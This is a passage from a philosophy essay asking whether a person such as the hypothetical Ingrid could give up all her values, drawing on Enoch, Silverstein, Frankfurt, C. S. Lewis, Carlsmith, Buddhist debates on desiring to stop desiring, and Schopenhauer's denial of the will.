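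In a second paper, from 2011, Enoch complained that this treats the sceptic as an opponent to defeat. He imagined a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that philosophers shouldn't write papers. She may be in an awkward position, but if her argument is good, other philosophers who write papers still have a problem. Enoch argued that constitutivists likewise owe *themselves* an explanation of why the standards of agency matter, even if no shmagent could demand one.

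Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he thinks it was a mistake to rely on the claim that agency is inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. They have to exercise their agency to leave it intentionally, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as his office isn't a prison because he has to do something in it before he can leave. He separates the question an agent asks from the one a shmagent would ask. Agents often ask whether to suspend their agency, for example when they consider a nap, a general anaesthetic or a third martini, and the standards of agency can recommend any of these. But he argues that questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view, so the shmagent's question doesn't expose a failure in constitutivism. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and argues that constitutivism isn't undermined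 even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

This dispute is about whether the standards of agency have authority, and we can leave it open. If having a certain aim is part of being an agent, Ingrid can't drop the aim and stay an agent, whether or not she has a reason to be one. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument. His objection bears on whether it would be *wrong* for her to give up all her values, including agency.

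### What people cannot bring themselves to do

Constitutivists look for something that every agent must care about, but Frankfurt was more interested in what particular people can't help caring about. In a 1982 essay he discussed Martin Luther, who, when the authorities told him to take back his writings, supposedly declared that he could do no other. Luther presumably could have spoken the words of a retraction, but he couldn't bring himself to, and he didn't want to be able to. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. It differs from an unwilling addict's craving, which the addict wishes had no power over him.

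In a later essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do it. When the time comes, she finds that she can't, although she still believes it would be best.

She has discovered that she can't hand the child over, but she may wish she could. She may despise her inability and ask her sister to do it while she is out. In that case her love is an obstacle to her, much as a fear of flying might be, and her inability is not a volitional necessity. It is one if she is glad that she can't do it and unwilling to take a pill that would make it easy.

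Even then, the mother is unable to give away her child, which is different from being unable to stop loving it. To stop loving it, she would need something like the pill that Gandhi refused, and she would presumably refuse it too. But if she could save the child only by becoming indifferent to it, as in one version of the armed robbery, her love would give her a reason to take the pill. If she still couldn't take it, she would seem to be protecting her love rather than the child.

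Volitional necessities also vary from person to person, and they can lapse. Years of separation might make it possible for the mother to do what she can't do now. So volitional necessities can explain why someone can't currently give up a particular value, but they don't show that every agent must value something.

Frankfurt argued more generally that someone free to choose all his priorities would have nothing left to choose them by. More freedom of this kind would disorient him, and he might no longer have a definite character.

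### C. S. Lewis on stepping outside value

The novelist and critic C. S. Lewis described such a predicament in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a future generation, the Conditioners, with the power to decide what everyone after them will value. Lewis himself believed in an objective morality that different cultures have recognised, which he called the Tao. The Conditioners regard moral judgements as products of psychological processes that they now control.

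They have to decide which values to produce, and Lewis asks how they could. They can't appeal to duty, because they are deciding whether anyone will keep a sense of duty. "Duty itself is up for trial", he writes, and "it cannot also be the judge". They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they know how concern for posterity arises and must decide whether to preserve it.

Lewis thought that the Conditioners would still act. Someone who scratches an itch doesn't claim that itches ought to be scratched, so learning that there are no objective values won't stop him. The Conditioners would therefore follow whichever impulse was strongest, and its strength would depend on heredity, digestion, the weather and chance associations. Some of their impulses might be kind, but the Conditioners would have no grounds for preferring the kind ones.

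On this account, people who give up all their values still act. They become something like Frankfurt's wantons, who have desires but don't care which of them prevail. Ferrero mentions becoming a wanton as one way to stop being a full agent without dying. Watson would say that the Conditioners still want things but no longer value anything.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that people can judge their values while they still hold them. Suppose we could make ourselves love rocks, suffering and cruelty instead of joy and beauty. We would refuse, because we love joy and beauty and don't want a world without them. Lewis would object that we are using our love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith agrees, but sees no confusion in this as long as we don't imagine that we are judging by some other standard. Gandhi likewise relies on the values he already has when he refuses the pill.

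Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis confuses giving up one's values with changing one's mind about what values are. Someone can come to believe that values are natural phenomena, with no objective authority, and still care about trees, paintings and other people.

A little evidence supports Lewis. In another essay, Carlsmith reports that friends of his who believe in objective values say they would be much less interested in things like helping others if they lost this belief. But people are not good at predicting how their own values would change.

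Carlsmith's reply seems right about people who gain the power to change their values. They can use some of their values to assess others, or assess the whole set by its own standards. Lewis would be right about people who had suspended all their values before choosing, because they could choose only on impulse or arbitrarily. But having the power to change every value doesn't force anyone to suspend them all first.

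### The desire to stop desiring

Some religious traditions seem to recommend giving up desire itself. Buddhists teach that craving causes suffering and that a certain path ends craving. In the late 1970s John Visvader and A. L. Herman discussed an apparent paradox in this teaching in the journal *Philosophy East and West*. As Herman put it, someone who desires to stop desiring has only replaced one desire with another. Similarly, the argument about Ingrid is that her choice to abandon her values expresses them.

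Herman thought the paradox was real and that seeing it could be useful. A person who understands that wanting to be free of desire will not free her from it may stop trying, and in letting go she finds what she was looking for.

In a 1980 reply, Wayne Alt denied that there was a paradox. Buddhists tell people to give up craving (*taṇhā* in early texts), and Alt argued that this doesn't cover every desire. If the wish for liberation isn't a craving, someone can have it and try to get rid of all her cravings without contradiction. Herman answered that the paradox remained.

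Alt's distinction removes the contradiction from the teaching, but the practical difficulty remains, because a meditator can crave liberation as badly as she used to crave success. Herman's account of letting go seems more useful to such a meditator than a better definition.

An early Buddhist text contains another answer. A brahmin called Unnabha tells the monk Ananda that nobody could abandon desire by means of desire, because the process would never end. Ananda asks whether he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether that desire subsided once he arrived. Unnabha agrees that it did. (The text uses the word *chanda* both for the desire that a person gives up and for the desire that helps her do it, so Ananda's answer doesn't depend on a distinction between two kinds.)

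A desire can help bring about its own end, which is why Ananda's reply works and the dated version of the argument about Ingrid fails. A desire to be free of all desires is unusual only because it must disappear at the moment it is satisfied.

Buddhist renunciation isn't an attempt to care about nothing, though. According to the tradition, the Buddha taught for forty-five years after his awakening, out of compassion, and the cravings people should give up include a craving for non-existence. Many Buddhists would deny that there is a lasting self who could have values, but the awakened person still teaches and doesn't kill, so something still guides what he does.

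### Schopenhauer's denial of the will

Arthur Schopenhauer admired Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ascetics. In *The World as Will and Representation*, first published in 1818, he argued that the inner nature of everything, including people, is a blind striving that he called the will. He believed that people suffer while they lack what they want and soon become bored when they get it. In a few saints, he thought, the will turns against itself. They give up sex, property and comfort, and become indifferent to whether they live or die.

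If a person is entirely will, it is hard to see what could deny the will. If the will denies itself, then it is still active. The intellect might deny it, but Schopenhauer held that the intellect normally serves the will, so he would have to explain how the intellect could suppress it.

Schopenhauer answered that nobody does it on purpose. Someone may come to see that all living things share one nature and one kind of suffering, and this knowledge quiets his will instead of giving it something new to pursue. The change comes suddenly, as if from outside, and Schopenhauer compared it to what Christians call grace. If he is right, the saint hasn't abandoned his values in the sense premise 2 requires, because he didn't choose to lose them.

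But Schopenhauer also said that ascetics have to struggle to preserve this state. As long as the body lives, the will can return, so they deliberately choose what they find unpleasant. A monk who chooses the harder of two beds seems to do it for the sake of something, perhaps the peace he is afraid of losing. Schopenhauer could say that the monk's denial of the will isn't yet complete. If it were, the monk would have no reason to prefer either bed.

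Schopenhauer thought that suicide normally affirms the will, because people who kill themselves want life and reject only the conditions in which they have to live it. He made an exception for an ascetic who has stopped willing so completely that he no longer eats. On his view, then, a person who ends their life for a reason is still affirming the will, and complete denial of the will isn't an act.

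### A last act or a lasting policy

A person can act to end her own agency. Silverstein mentions people who make themselves unconscious so that torture or blackmail won't work on them, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Their values recommend these acts. As Ferrero says, someone who decides to leave agency must remain an agent until she has carried out the decision, including taking the necessary means. She doesn't have to remain one afterward. The unconscious person will still have her values when she wakes, just as a sleeping parent still loves his children. The soldier has no values after the explosion, but he is no longer an agent either, so his case doesn't show that an agent can exist without values.

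Adopting a policy of valuing nothing while continuing to make decisions would be different. Suppose Ingrid resolves never to care about anything again. The next day her grandson falls off his bicycle, and she feels an urge to pick him up. If she leaves him there for the sake of her policy, she values the policy. If she picks him up because he is hurt, she has broken it. She might toss a coin without caring how it lands, but then she isn't following the policy, even if her behaviour happens to fit it.

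She could instead take a drug that made her permanently indifferent to everything while leaving her awake and able to move. Taking the drug would be the last choice her values guided. She wouldn't need a policy afterwards, because she would have no urges to resist. She might sit still or wander about. She would be an agent, if at all, only in the thin sense that the indifferent chess program is one.

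Ferrero imagines an agent who discovers that she has no reason to be an agent at all, in any circumstances. He thinks rationality would then require her to stop immediately. But any step she took to stop would be a response to a reason, and so an exercise of the agency she was supposed to give up. She could meet this requirement only if she simply vanished, and vanishing isn't something she can do. He suggests that the question that led her to this discovery may not be legitimate.

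Ingrid might similarly conclude that nothing is worth caring about. This wouldn't give her a reason to give up her values, because giving them up wouldn't be worth doing either. She could go on picking up her grandson when he falls.
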